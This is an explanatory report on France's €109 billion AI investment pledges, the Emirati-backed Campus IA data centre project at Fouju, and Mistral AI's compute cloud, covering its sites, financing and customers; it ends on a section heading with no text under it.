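# Mistral Compute and the Franco-Emirati AI campus in France's €109 billion investment plan

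## What the €109 billion announced in February 2025 consisted of

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in artificial intelligence in France, most of it for data centres. The largest item came from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and was for a one-gigawatt campus, which a company called Campus IA is now developing at Fouju, south-east of Paris. In June 2025 the French company Mistral AI announced Mistral Compute, its own cloud business. The campus and Mistral Compute are separate projects, though some of the same companies are behind both.

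Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), made mainly by the American company Nvidia. The industry measures compute by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because a count of chips would go out of date with each new generation and the power available at a site sets a hard limit on what can run there.

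The developers of the Fouju site plan 1 GW of IT power, which supplies only the computers. This requires 1.4 GW from the grid, which also covers cooling and other needs. Both figures circulate for the site, and confusing them produces an error of about 40%. They come from Bpifrance representatives' sworn testimony at a parliamentary inquiry's hearing on digital dependence, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2026). Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, holds a minority stake in Campus IA. The majority shareholder is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company for AI. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the technology group G42 founded MGX in 2024, according to the Observatoire des multinationales' *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship sovereign data center*. The French company Mistral AI develops language models and the assistant Le Chat.

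A pledge is a public statement of intent to invest, and it need not be backed by a contract, financing or a building. An investment can go through five stages. The first is stated intent, when a company or a state names a sum but can drop it with no consequence beyond embarrassment. The second is a framework agreement, in which governments sign up to a common aim but usually nobody is obliged to pay. The third is a signed contract (for land, a grid connection, chips or a customer's lease), which creates obligations that a court can enforce. The fourth is closed financing, when lenders and shareholders have committed the money for a defined project. The fifth is an operating site, where the computers are running and in use. Not every project goes through all five stages, and a large campus can have its land under contract years before anyone finances the buildings.

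Macron first gave the figure on 9 February, the eve of the summit, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank. In a speech the next day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he described the €109 billion as private investment, foreign and French, "confirmed" at the summit. That word was stronger than the commitments behind it justified. The Direction générale des Entreprises (2025), the economy ministry's business directorate, later used "announced", while *Souveraineté numérique* (EGE, 2026), a report from a Paris school of economic intelligence, describes the money as already "mobilised".

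The €109 billion Macron announced in a single week was more than twice the total announced at Choose France, the government's regular summit for international investors, since the first one in 2018. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs (2025) put the summit's total at €46.9 billion across 178 announcements.

### The breakdown

*FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025) is a partial list compiled for Reuters from the companies and the Élysée, the French presidency. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* adds the French telecoms group Iliad. The shares below are fractions of €109 billion, and the last column shows where each item was on the scale of stages in February 2025.

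| Investor | Sum | Share | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | 28–46% | Framework agreement between governments |
| Brookfield (Canadian investment firm) | €20 billion | 18% | Stated intent |
| Fluidstack (AI cloud company) | €10 billion, first phase | 9% | Memorandum of understanding with the French government |
| Digital Realty (data centre landlord) | up to €6 billion | up to 6% | Stated intent |
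| Apollo (American asset manager) | $5 billion, about €4.8 billion | 4% | Initial tranche of funding |
| Iliad | €3 billion | 3% | Stated intent |
| Amazon | €1.2 billion | 1% | Stated intent, from May 2024 |
| Equinix (data centre operator) | €0.63 billion | under 1% | Stated intent |
| Mistral AI | no sum given | – | Stated intent |

The named items total about €76 billion if the UAE invests €30 billion and €96 billion if it invests €50 billion. That leaves between €13 billion and €33 billion from investors that neither list itemises. Capacity Media mentions Orange and Thales as companies looking to commit, but gives no amounts.

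Hardly anything in the table had passed the second stage. Apollo's money came closest to closed financing, since Stargardter reports that the firm had put up a first tranche, but it was for AI-related energy projects rather than compute itself. Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding and wanted its supercomputer operational by 2026, but such a memorandum normally states what the parties hope to agree. Capacity Media reports that Brookfield would invest up to €15 billion of its €20 billion through Data4, a data centre company it already owned.

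Some of the money was not new. Amazon had pledged its €1.2 billion at Choose France in May 2024, as part of a €6 billion plan for cloud infrastructure running to 2031, so the sum is presumably counted in both the Choose France and summit totals. Equinix's €630 million was part of a €750 million pledge, and the Emirati agreement, the largest item, came a few days before the summit opened. It is also unclear how much of Iliad's €3 billion was for France, because Capacity Media's headline called the pledge a European push.

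Macron called the investment "private", but the largest investor, MGX, is an offshoot of a sovereign fund and therefore state-backed. The label fits only in the sense that the money did not come from French taxpayers, and even that was no longer quite true once Bpifrance took its stake in Campus IA. French public spending on AI is far smaller than these figures. A deputy at an Assemblée nationale hearing in January 2026 put it at €2.5 billion since 2018.

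Foreign investors account for €73 billion to €93 billion of the €109 billion, or 67 to 85%, counting Fluidstack, which began in Britain. The only French sum in the table is Iliad's. Non-European players also account for over 90% of the electrical power reserved for data centre projects in France, according to the inquiry's final report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), as cited in *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026). That share covers all projects in the country, including many unrelated to the summit.

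Stargardter's list includes Mistral's plan to launch the largest supercomputer in Europe, but gives no sum or location. Capacity Media reports only that Mistral had that week announced a cluster for training its models. Mistral's data centre in Essonne, south of Paris, was therefore not on the list, at least not as a site with a stated sum, so nobody can trace Mistral's later spending there to a specific item in the €109 billion.

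### The France-UAE agreement of 6 February 2025

The document behind the Emirati figure is the UAE-France Framework for Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence. *UAE French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), on the UAE president's official site, mohamedbinzayed.ae, lists the signatories as Khaldoon Al Mubarak for the UAE and, for France, the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and the economy minister, Éric Lombard. Macron and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the ceremony. Al Mubarak also runs Mubadala, the fund that set up MGX; a photo caption in BTA's *France Macron* (2026) identifies him as Mubadala's chief executive.

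According to official accounts, Al Mubarak and the two ministers signed the partnership during Sheikh Mohamed's visit to Paris. *UAE* (French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, 2025) dates the signing to 6 February 2025. Thierry Sommelet, the Bpifrance director who sits on Campus IA's board, gave a different account to the Assemblée nationale in April 2026, saying that the two presidents had signed it in 2024. Talks may well have begun that year.

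The framework covered much more than one campus. The law firm Akin Gump's *UAE and French signed UAE-France Framework for Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists investments in both countries' AI sectors, purchases of leading-edge chips, data centre infrastructure and the training of talent. Middle East AI News' *France, UAE deal to build 1 Gigawatt AI data centre* adds "virtual data embassies", in which one country stores data on servers in another while keeping it under its own law. The wording was tentative throughout. Reuters reported on the day that the two leaders "committed to exploring collaborations", and the Emirati account refers to "targeting" investment in a 1 GW campus.

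The amount was less definite than the headlines suggested. *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune, quotes the Élysée's statement that the centre's maximum size of 1 GW "represents investments of 30 to 50 billion euros". Read literally, that is an estimate of what such a campus costs, not a sum that the UAE undertook to pay. The French foreign ministry attributed the investments to a consortium of French and Emirati "champions", which implies that some of the money would be French. Within days, w.media's *UAE, France to develop 1 GW data center campus* (2025) reported €50 billion with no lower bound. Reuters gave the range in dollars instead of euros, a difference of only about 3% at the time.

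In their accounts, the two governments did not say where the campus would be built, who belonged to the consortium, how its members would split the cost, or who would use the machines. EnterpriseAM's *UAE + France to pour USD bns in AI data center partnership* noted that the Emirati state news agency gave no further details about the data centre or the other investments. Campus IA has since bought land at Fouju, which settles the location and means that part of the Emirati pledge is now backed by signed contracts. As of April 2026, nobody had signed up to occupy the campus.

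### How far the pledges had got by 2026

The latest official count dates from 30 January 2026, when Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, brought the investors together at the economy ministry. According to the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), the state had identified 63 sites suitable for data centres, and investors had secured 26 of them. Macron had spoken of 35 available sites a year earlier. Of the 13 investors that had made announcements at the AI summit or at two later Choose France events, more than 75% had secured a site or were securing one.

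This count covers sites and companies rather than euros, so it gives a small project the same weight as the UAE's. It also pools three separate rounds of pledges, and "in the process of" securing a site could mean almost anything. The count comes from the government that had promoted the pledges. It does not show how much of the €109 billion has been contracted, let alone spent.

The ministry's figures for power are more useful. Investors were seeking 28.6 GW in all, of which 5.8 GW, about a fifth, had both a site and a commitment on a grid connection. The commitment matters because a request alone is weak evidence that a project will be built. Arnaud Caudoux, Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, told the inquiry that the grid operator RTE had received requests for 80 GW, roughly the capacity of the whole French nuclear fleet, and that this would never happen. Some applicants join the queue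 only to sell their place. At the summit, Macron had promoted France's spare electricity. The country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the previous year, an average of about 10 GW, which would cover the 5.8 GW but only about a third of the 28.6 GW.

Independent forecasts in euros seem to cast doubt on the pledges. The Conseil régional d'Île-de-France's *Rapport n° CR 2026-039* (2026) cites a June 2025 barometer in which the consultancy EY-Parthenon forecasts €16 billion of data centre investment nationally, with installed capacity reaching 2 to 2.3 GW by 2030. The public works federation FNTP expects €43 billion between 2025 and 2035, according to ConstructionBTP's *La FNTP estime à 43 Mds€ les investissements consacrés aux infrastructures* (2026). These forecasts equal 15% and 39% of the €109 billion.

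But the sums probably do not measure the same thing. Working back five years from EY-Parthenon's forecast using its growth rate of 22% a year gives roughly 1.3 GW of new capacity, or about €12 billion per gigawatt. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques arrived at a similar unit cost, €250 billion to €300 billion for 20 GW. The Élysée's range for the Emirati campus is €30 billion to €50 billion for one gigawatt. Most likely, the higher figure includes the chips, which cost more than the buildings, and the lower ones do not. Comparing gigawatts avoids this problem. Four months after the summit, EY-Parthenon expected all of France to add only a little more capacity by 2030 than the UAE had pledged for one campus.

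Other investment totals appear to measure announcements rather than spending. Montor (2026), in *Data centers*, cites the research firm Trendeo's figure of €67 billion of data centre investment in France in 2025, for 2,800 jobs. Trendeo tracks announced projects, and €67 billion in one year would be four times what EY-Parthenon forecast through 2030. The EGE report cites the UN trade body's figure of $69 billion in nine months, which also covers announced investment.

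France has received more pledges since the February 2025 summit. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reports a total close to the summit's, but for Choose France in June 2026. Of that total, €75 billion came from the Japanese group SoftBank. Chang also reports warnings that grid constraints and permits could delay delivery. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported more data centre announcements in late November. Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, put the June total lower, at €93 billion, and separated firm contractual commitments from conditional ceilings and multi-year plans. The firm commitments came to €45 billion, all of it from SoftBank. The ministry's January count does not divide the €109 billion this way.

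## The Fouju campus: who owns it, what it sells and how far it has got

Campus IA is essentially a land developer. Bpifrance's Thierry Sommelet told the Assemblée nationale under oath on 21 April 2026 that the company finds and buys land, obtains the grid connection and building permits, and then passes plots to data centre developers. The developers pay partly in cash and partly with a stake in their own projects. Campus IA does not expect to be the only investor in the buildings, and it does not need to own GPUs under this model.

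### From landowner to end user

The site is a business park of about 70 hectares. A grouping of local councils, the Communauté de communes Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, still owned it in December 2025, when Durand and Gillard reported in *Bilan de la concertation* (2025) on the public consultation they had overseen. By April 2026, Sommelet was telling deputies that Campus IA had bought its land.

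A developer then takes a plot and pays for a building, with its cooling and backup power. Sommelet said that Khazna, an Emirati data centre operator in which MGX holds shares, was meant to operate part of the site. If Khazna also takes a plot, MGX will be on both sides of the deal, as majority owner of the seller and part-owner of the buyer. A low price would benefit Khazna at the expense of Bpifrance, which holds shares in the seller. Such deals are common in property development, and shareholders' agreements often have rules for them, but Campus IA's agreement is confidential.

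Some of the building operator's customers rent space, power and cooling for their own machines, which is known as colocation. Others rent GPUs that somebody else has installed, known as GPU as a service. A cloud company might lease half a building, fill it with chips and rent those out to hundreds of businesses, so a chatbot user would be several contracts away from Campus IA.

GreenVoice's petition against the campus, *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, describes it as devoted entirely to generative AI. Sommelet expected a mix of hosting, storage, ordinary cloud services and GPU rental, depending on which operators came. But he said that customers who want a lot of capacity mostly want it for AI, so the petition may turn out to be roughly right. In 2025 Bpifrance worried about finding enough customers. By April 2026 requests came to three or four times what the site could supply,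 most of them from American customers.

The permits suggest how a plot might change hands. According to Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), the prefect authorised three companies, Campus AI SPV1, SPV2 and SPV4, to operate one data centre each. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, is a company set up to hold a single project. A developer could take over a building by buying shares in its SPV. The SPV would keep the permit, and Campus IA would keep the remaining shares. That would fit Sommelet's description, but none of the partners has confirmed that it is the plan.

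### The shareholders

The four partners announced their joint venture on 19 May 2025 at the Choose France summit in Versailles. École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) also lists Bouygues, the electricity company EDF, RTE, the fibre company Sipartech and the school as partners, but they hold no shares.

The joint venture, Campus IA, had only one shareholder for about half a year after the signing ceremony. Petitjean (2026) examined the company's filings in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship "sovereign" data center project*, written for the Observatoire des multinationales, a French organisation that investigates large companies. The founders set up Campus IA through a shell company in April 2025, and in June MGX was its sole shareholder. Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia bought in only in December, and all four shareholders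 put in more capital in March 2026.

From the partly redacted filings, Petitjean works out these stakes:

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| MGX | 70% |
| Bpifrance | 25% |
| Nvidia | 4% |
| Mistral AI | 1% |

Under oath, Sommelet confirmed that MGX holds the majority but gave no percentages. An MGX executive, Thibaud Desfossés, runs the company.

The percentages also don't show how much power Bpifrance has. Campus IA is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of company whose founders can largely decide who votes on what, so a 25% shareholder could have a veto over every land sale or no veto at all. When the inquiry's rapporteur asked what conditions Bpifrance had set, Sommelet replied that some of this fell under the shareholders' agreement and that the bank might answer in writing. He said its mandate was to keep the head office in France, attract French and European developers and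 ensure that research and education benefit. The partners had by then agreed to fund doctoral theses at École Polytechnique, which Sommelet called a modest start.

Several people who attended the local consultation meetings told Petitjean that the developers refused to discuss the financing, the shareholding or the state's means of control, calling them trade secrets.

### How much power the site would use

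The partners' headline figures are 1 GW of IT power and 1.4 GW from the grid, but the planning documents describe a slightly smaller site. *Projet Campus IA* (2026), a set of slides by opponents, puts the IT power at 848 MW across 11 data centres. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report of June 2026, cites the regional environmental authority's estimate of about 850 MW, presumably the same figure.

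Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre* puts annual consumption at up to 10.5 terawatt-hours, which is an average draw of 1.2 GW, or 1.4 times 848 MW. A plausible reading is that the computers in the planned buildings would take about 850 MW, the whole site would draw 1.2 GW at full load, and the 1.4 GW connection leaves some margin. The 1 GW figure would then be an approximation, or a target that needs one or two more buildings.

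It takes well over a million French homes to consume 850 MW, far more than the 200,000 in AFP's comparison. AFP's figure would mean that each home uses 37 megawatt-hours a year, several times what a typical household uses.

Under a contract signed with Campus IA on 26 January 2026, RTE will supply the site with 240 MW by the end of 2027, followed by "a second stage of 700 MW" before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). RTE will design the equipment so that the supply can eventually rise to 1,400 MW, but the remaining 460 to 700 MW has no date. The remainder depends on whether the 700 MW includes the first 240 MW or is added to it, for a total of 940 MW. The first reading seems more likely because *palier*, the French word translated here as "stage", usually means a level that one reaches.

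The first 240 MW stage of the grid connection also looks too small to fully supply the first buildings. Campus IA plans to open three data centres in early 2028, and the opponents' slides list the first at 130 MW of grid power and 80 MW of IT power. Three of that size would need 390 MW from the grid, so they could open but not run at full capacity until RTE delivers more.

This was the first contract under RTE's "fast track", a quicker connection procedure for a small number of suitable sites. RTE had announced the procedure at the February 2025 summit, and the energy regulator approved it that spring.

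### What the campus would cost, and who would pay

AFP puts the cost of the whole campus at €50 billion, and Compare the Cloud puts it at €30 billion to €50 billion. The Élysée gave the same range in February 2025, so AFP's figure is probably the top of that early estimate rather than a new costing.

Press coverage has also put the cost of a first phase at €8.5 billion, but the figure is hard to interpret because no one has said whether it includes chips. At €50 billion per gigawatt with chips included, it would pay for 170 MW of IT power, almost exactly what RTE's first 240 MW could feed. Data centres without chips cost roughly €12 billion per gigawatt, so the same sum would build about 700 MW.

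The €7.5 billion reported in coverage of the June 2026 expansion is for a second campus elsewhere in France, not Fouju. The partners' announcement, as carried by Gulf Today, gives no sum but describes the second site as doubling the initial investment by the consortium and its partners. The €7.5 billion is most likely a similar opening investment, since it is close to the €8.5 billion for Fouju's first phase. It cannot be the price of the whole expansion, which would cost €80 billion or more at €50 billion per gigawatt.

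None of these sums is the amount the four shareholders will spend. AFP writes that they are "funding the Fouju development", but under the model Sommelet described to the Assemblée nationale, developers would pay for much of the construction. Whoever installs the GPUs would presumably pay for them. Sommelet said Bpifrance's investment was not extraordinary, because so far it covered only the land business, but he did not give the amount.

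The best-documented construction spending is a contract for the substation and shared works. According to World Construction Network, the contractor Eiffage won it in June 2026, and it is worth over €120 million, or about 0.25% of €50 billion.

### Progress by late 2026

In May 2025, the partners expected construction to begin in the second half of 2026 and operations to begin by 2028, and the project has so far kept to that schedule. Most of the dates below come from the calendar that Brie des Rivières et Châteaux published.

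| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Partners announce the joint venture |
| 13 October – 23 November 2025 | Voluntary public consultation |
| 26 January 2026 | Grid connection contract with RTE |
| 30 April – 30 May 2026 | Public inquiry |
| 1 June 2026 | Mistral becomes the first customer, for up to 200 MW |
| 23 July 2026 | Authorities approve the change to Fouju's local plan |
| 29 July 2026 | Prefect grants environmental permits |
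| 28 August 2026 | Campus IA obtains the building permit for the first phase |
| September 2026 | First-phase works begin |
| Early 2028 | Planned opening of three data centres, the training building and the substation |

The works that began in September are probably ground preparation, with most of the building to follow next year. Sommelet told deputies in April that the first works were already under way, but the calendar's heading puts the first-phase works in 2027 and 2028. Archaeologists are due to keep digging on 15 hectares, about a fifth of the site, until the end of 2026.

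The operating permits cover three of the 11 or 12 planned data centres. The public inquiry also covered the later ones, but the August building permit is for the first phase only. Fouju has one announced customer and signed contracts for its grid connection and substation, which is more than most of the projects pledged at the summit have. But the partners reported no closed financing for any building in their announcements of May 2025, January 2026 and June 2026, and no lender has publicly committed.

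At the Choose France summit in June 2026, the partners raised their goal to 3 GW across France but gave no date for reaching it. They called the choice of a second site "imminent" but do not appear to have named one since. Gulf Today describes the 3 GW as "compute capacity", which would normally mean IT power. In that case, Fouju would account for 1 GW and other sites for 2 GW. If the figure means grid power, like the 1.4 GW given for Fouju in the same article, other sites would account for 1.6 GW.

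### The dispute at Fouju

French law did not require the developers to consult the public before applying for permits. Campus IA (2025) says in its consultation file that it and RTE jointly asked the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), the independent body that oversees public debate on large projects, to appoint guarantors. The two guarantors, Durand and Gillard, found that the public broadly appreciated the developers' file and explanations. They called participation moderate, with 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the last. Fouju has only 650 inhabitants, but the meetings also drew officials, companies and associations from outside.

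In a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy argued that Campus IA had used the consultation to win over the population, above all local councillors, with promises of tax revenue. The consultation's guarantors suggested a more accurate name than "Campus IA", such as a platform or network of data centres, and asked for details on noise, water, heat, backup generators and data protection. They also informed the state of participants' demand for a national moratorium on data centres.

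The regional environmental authority, the MRAe, gives advisory opinions on large projects. Terra Daily reports that it called the campus's scale "extraordinary". Compare the Cloud reports that it also raised concerns about leaks of persistent pollutants from the cooling fluids and about waste heat, only part of which the operators would recover. Fouju's mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, who supports the project, acknowledged that there was no plan to reuse all of the heat.

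Sommelet said that the developers had promised to use no outside water, because the local councils insisted that the campus should not draw on the water table. That promise makes objections about power and chemicals harder to answer, since cooling without evaporating water generally takes more electricity and relies on refrigeration machines. The environmental group FNE 77 fears that the site's 680 cooling units will release PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" found in many refrigerants.

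The campus would use 10.5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, half as much again as the French rail network's 7, which would make it the country's biggest single consumer. Actual use may be lower. RTE, the grid operator, said that data centres it had connected in the previous two or three years were using only about 20% of the capacity they had asked for. At that rate Fouju would need about 2.5 terawatt-hours. That estimate is probably too low, because new data centres take years to fill and AI chips tend to run closer to full load than ordinary servers. The developers also argue that French electricity is mostly nuclear and so emits little carbon.

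The 613 backup generators are the opponents' best-known figure. Their combined electrical output is probably just under 2 GW, a believable reserve for a site with a 1.4 GW connection. Compare the Cloud gives 4.6 GW, about the same as EDF's entire fleet of thermal power stations in France, but that would mean 7.5 MW per generator, more than twice the output of the diesel sets that data centres usually install. The higher figure probably measures the heat in the fuel, which is how French permits rate engines. Air pollution remains a concern because operators have to test the engines regularly. The same article puts fuel needs at 30,000 tonnes a year, enough to run every generator at full power for about three days. That seems a lot for testing, and it may instead be the amount the site would store.

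Opponents describe the site, which has not yet been built on, as 70 hectares of farmland, while the councils had set it aside as a business park. Sommelet said that the developers had enlarged the site after finding birds that were expected to nest there. Wochenmayer pointed out that the site is 2.8 km from the village and that other proposals for the land would have brought more traffic. The guarantors nevertheless recorded worries about noise among people living closer, and worries that the campus would add to traffic from a planned prison next door.

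Fouju's mayor expects the data centres to bring the village millions of euros a year. Its annual budget is €650,000, of which 90% goes on running costs. FNE 77 considers the project's economic value questionable and says that the planning documents play down the disruption. The backers promise 300 to 500 jobs, which at €50 billion comes to at least €100 million of investment per job. That is normal for data centres, because most of the money goes on machines, but it makes employment one of the weaker arguments for building one.

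The dispute has now moved to the courts. Soon after the July permits, environmental groups launched a challenge over the generators, cooling fluids and heat, Compare the Cloud reported. Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the challengers, counted five cases on 9 October, four of them new. It also wrongly called the site Mistral's data centre, though Mistral has only a 1% stake. Two weeks later, *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*, by the climate strategy professor Xavier Blot, put the number at six. In France a legal challenge does not stop construction unless a judge suspends the permit, so Campus IA can keep working in the meantime. The greater risk may be to its financing, because lenders often wait until a permit can no longer be contested, and a case with appeals could last beyond the planned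 opening in early 2028.

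## Mistral Compute and its links to the campus

Mistral Compute is a cloud service for which Mistral AI installs GPUs in data centres and rents them to other organisations, along with the software that runs on them. Campus IA only prepares land and power for data centre developers. The two are easy to confuse because Mistral and Nvidia are involved in both, and Mistral announced its cloud on 11 June 2025, three weeks after the partners announced the campus.

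In its launch post, *Mistral Compute* (2025), Mistral AI said that it had found GPUs scarce and the software for them patchy, had built its own platform for training models, and would now open it to customers. The same day, Nvidia (2025) said it was working with Mistral on a cloud platform that would have 18,000 of its Grace Blackwell systems in the first phase and expand to several sites in 2026. Neither announcement gave a price or delivery dates, but the first machines arrived the following month.

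### What customers buy

Mistral AI's product page *Mistral Compute*, which has the same title as the launch post, lists three levels of service: bare metal, managed clusters and APIs.

With bare metal, the customer rents whole servers and installs its own software. This suits a company that already trains models and has engineers who can keep hundreds of GPUs working together.

In a managed cluster, Mistral also runs the software that shares out the machines. Slurm queues training jobs and assigns GPUs to each. Kubernetes keeps services such as chatbots running and restarts them when a server fails. The customer submits the work, follows it on dashboards, and can keep the encryption keys to its stored data.

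Customers who use an API (application programming interface) do not have to manage servers. Their software sends a request, such as a contract to summarise, to a model that Mistral hosts, and gets the answer back. In August 2026 Mistral let these customers choose whether the processing happens in Europe or the United States, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). It also said it would host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral promises 99.9% uptime on its "priority tier", which allows almost nine hours of outage a year.

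All the sites Mistral has announced are in Europe, so the American option presumably runs on rented machines. Mistral has rented GPU clusters from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, since 2023, according to CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds With NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*.

Mistral's cloud business got its first external customers in March 2026, nine months after its launch, according to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. At the launch, Mistral thanked ten partners, including BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales, for their "support", which is a weaker commitment than an order. In August 2026 Mistral AI said that most of its customers still ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments.

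### What is running at Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral's first site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel in Essonne, next to a centre of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* linked the service to the Essonne data centre from the start. The French company Eclairion built the data centre and Mistral supplies the GPUs, so Mistral is in effect a colocation tenant. According to Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* (2026), the IT power available to Mistral there is due to reach 44 MW with the chips it financed in March 2026.

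Chip counts for the site differ. In mid-2026 Nvidia wrote that Mistral's first deployment was operational with "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems". But the loan Mistral arranged that March was for 13,800 units of a newer model, the GB300.

The 13,800 GB300s are almost certainly part of the planned 18,000 GPUs, which Nvidia described in June 2025 as "Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs". The GB200 uses Blackwell and the GB300 uses the improved Blackwell Ultra, so the total included both models from the beginning. Subtracting the 13,800 leaves about 4,200 GB200s, though neither company has confirmed that split.

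The 44 MW power supply also fits 18,000 GPUs better than 31,800. A standard rack of 72 of these GPUs draws roughly 120 to 140 kilowatts, so 18,000 GPUs need 30 to 35 MW, which leaves some power for networking and storage. Mistral would need at least 53 MW for 31,800 GPUs. Nvidia's word "systems" must also mean single GPUs, because 18,000 racks would draw over 2 GW, twice what the developers plan at Fouju.

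It is less certain how many of the 18,000 are in use. Nvidia's post implies that all of them were by mid-2026. Mistral AI confirms only that GB200 racks arrived in July 2025 and were in production use by February 2026, and that GB300s began to arrive in December 2025. Even if only the confirmed GB200s are in use, Bruyères is an operating site, which is the last of the five stages of an investment, while Fouju has no data centre yet.

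Fluidstack, the AI cloud company that had pledged €10 billion at the Paris summit, was due to integrate the cluster at Bruyères. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had dropped out of a different French project, at Bosquel in the Somme. Laurent, citing that report, writes that the company preferred to concentrate its investment in the United States. It is unclear whether Fluidstack is still involved at Bruyères, because Mistral did not name its industrial partners when it announced the loan.

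Bosquel has since found another backer. It is one of three sites in the first part of SoftBank's plan, according to Choose France's *Dossier de presse* (2026). Some of the money pledged in June 2026 therefore appears to replace a pledge from February 2025, and the two should not simply be added together.

### Other sites and the targets

Mistral announced a second French site in May 2026, a 10 MW data centre at Les Ulis, also in Essonne. It is for inference (running finished models), whereas Bruyères is mainly for training them. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) reported that the site would be fully operational in the third quarter of 2026 and put Mistral's whole building programme, in France and Sweden, at €4 billion.

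The Swedish site is at Borlänge, where Mistral is working with the data centre company EcoDataCenter. Rallies' *Microsoft-Backed Mistral Allocates €1.2 Billion for Swedish AI Data Center* reports that the site will cost €1.2 billion, open in 2027 and use Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell.

Mistral aims for 200 MW across Europe by 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. Bruyères and Les Ulis total 54 MW. The Élysée's range for the Emirati campus is €30 billion to €50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, €1.2 billion would buy 24 to 40 MW at Borlänge. It would buy more if the money is mostly for chips, but roughly half of the 2027 target still seems to have no named site, with about a year left if "by 2027" means the end of that year.

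The 2030 target matches the planned IT power of the Fouju campus, but it covers Mistral's capacity across the European Union. Mistral has not said whether any space it takes at Fouju would count towards the target.

### Who is paying for it

The March 2026 loan of $830 million (€722 million) came from Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG. Dividing it by 13,800 GPUs gives about $60,000 per GPU, or $4.3 million for a rack of 72. This is a rough price because Mistral may have paid part of the bill from its own funds, and w.media writes that the loan also supported construction.

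At the same cost and power use per GPU, €4 billion would buy Mistral enough chips for about 190 MW. The building programme could therefore come close to the 2027 target if landlords such as Eclairion paid for the buildings. Chips for the full gigawatt would cost about €21 billion, as much as investors think Mistral is worth.

Mistral has started selling capacity in advance, as European Compute Units, to help close that gap. A company commits money now for several years of access to Mistral's machines, at whichever level of service it needs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that buyers commit for around five years with no early exit, and that the first five are ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM. The 1 GW in the title is what Mistral aims to build, not what these five have bought.

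Long commitments matter because a lender can count on the income. The buyers take the risk that Mistral builds late, or that compute gets much cheaper before their five-year commitments end.

Two of the five are also less independent of Mistral than ordinary customers. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder, with 11%, according to École Polytechnique (2025). Caisse des Dépôts, a French state institution, owns about half of Bpifrance, which is a shareholder in Mistral and one of its lenders. As Stanciuc points out, an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand in the open market.

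Microsoft's order is probably better evidence of demand and may well be larger. In July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral announced a "multibillion dollar commitment" under which Microsoft will use part of Mistral's European capacity for its own cloud and AI services (Microsoft, 2026). Mistral will add thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* (2026) places the capacity in France, but the companies' joint release mentions only Europe. Sweden is at least as likely, since Mistral plans to install Vera Rubin GPUs at Borlänge. Neither company has linked the deal to Fouju.

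In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion in new share capital at a valuation of about €21 billion. Samsung, PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund led the round, according to *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft). Microsoft did not take part. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said the money would go towards powering its models and research, so it is unclear how much will be spent on the data centres. He expected annual recurring revenue of $1 billion by the end of the year.

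### Whether Gulf investors own part of Mistral

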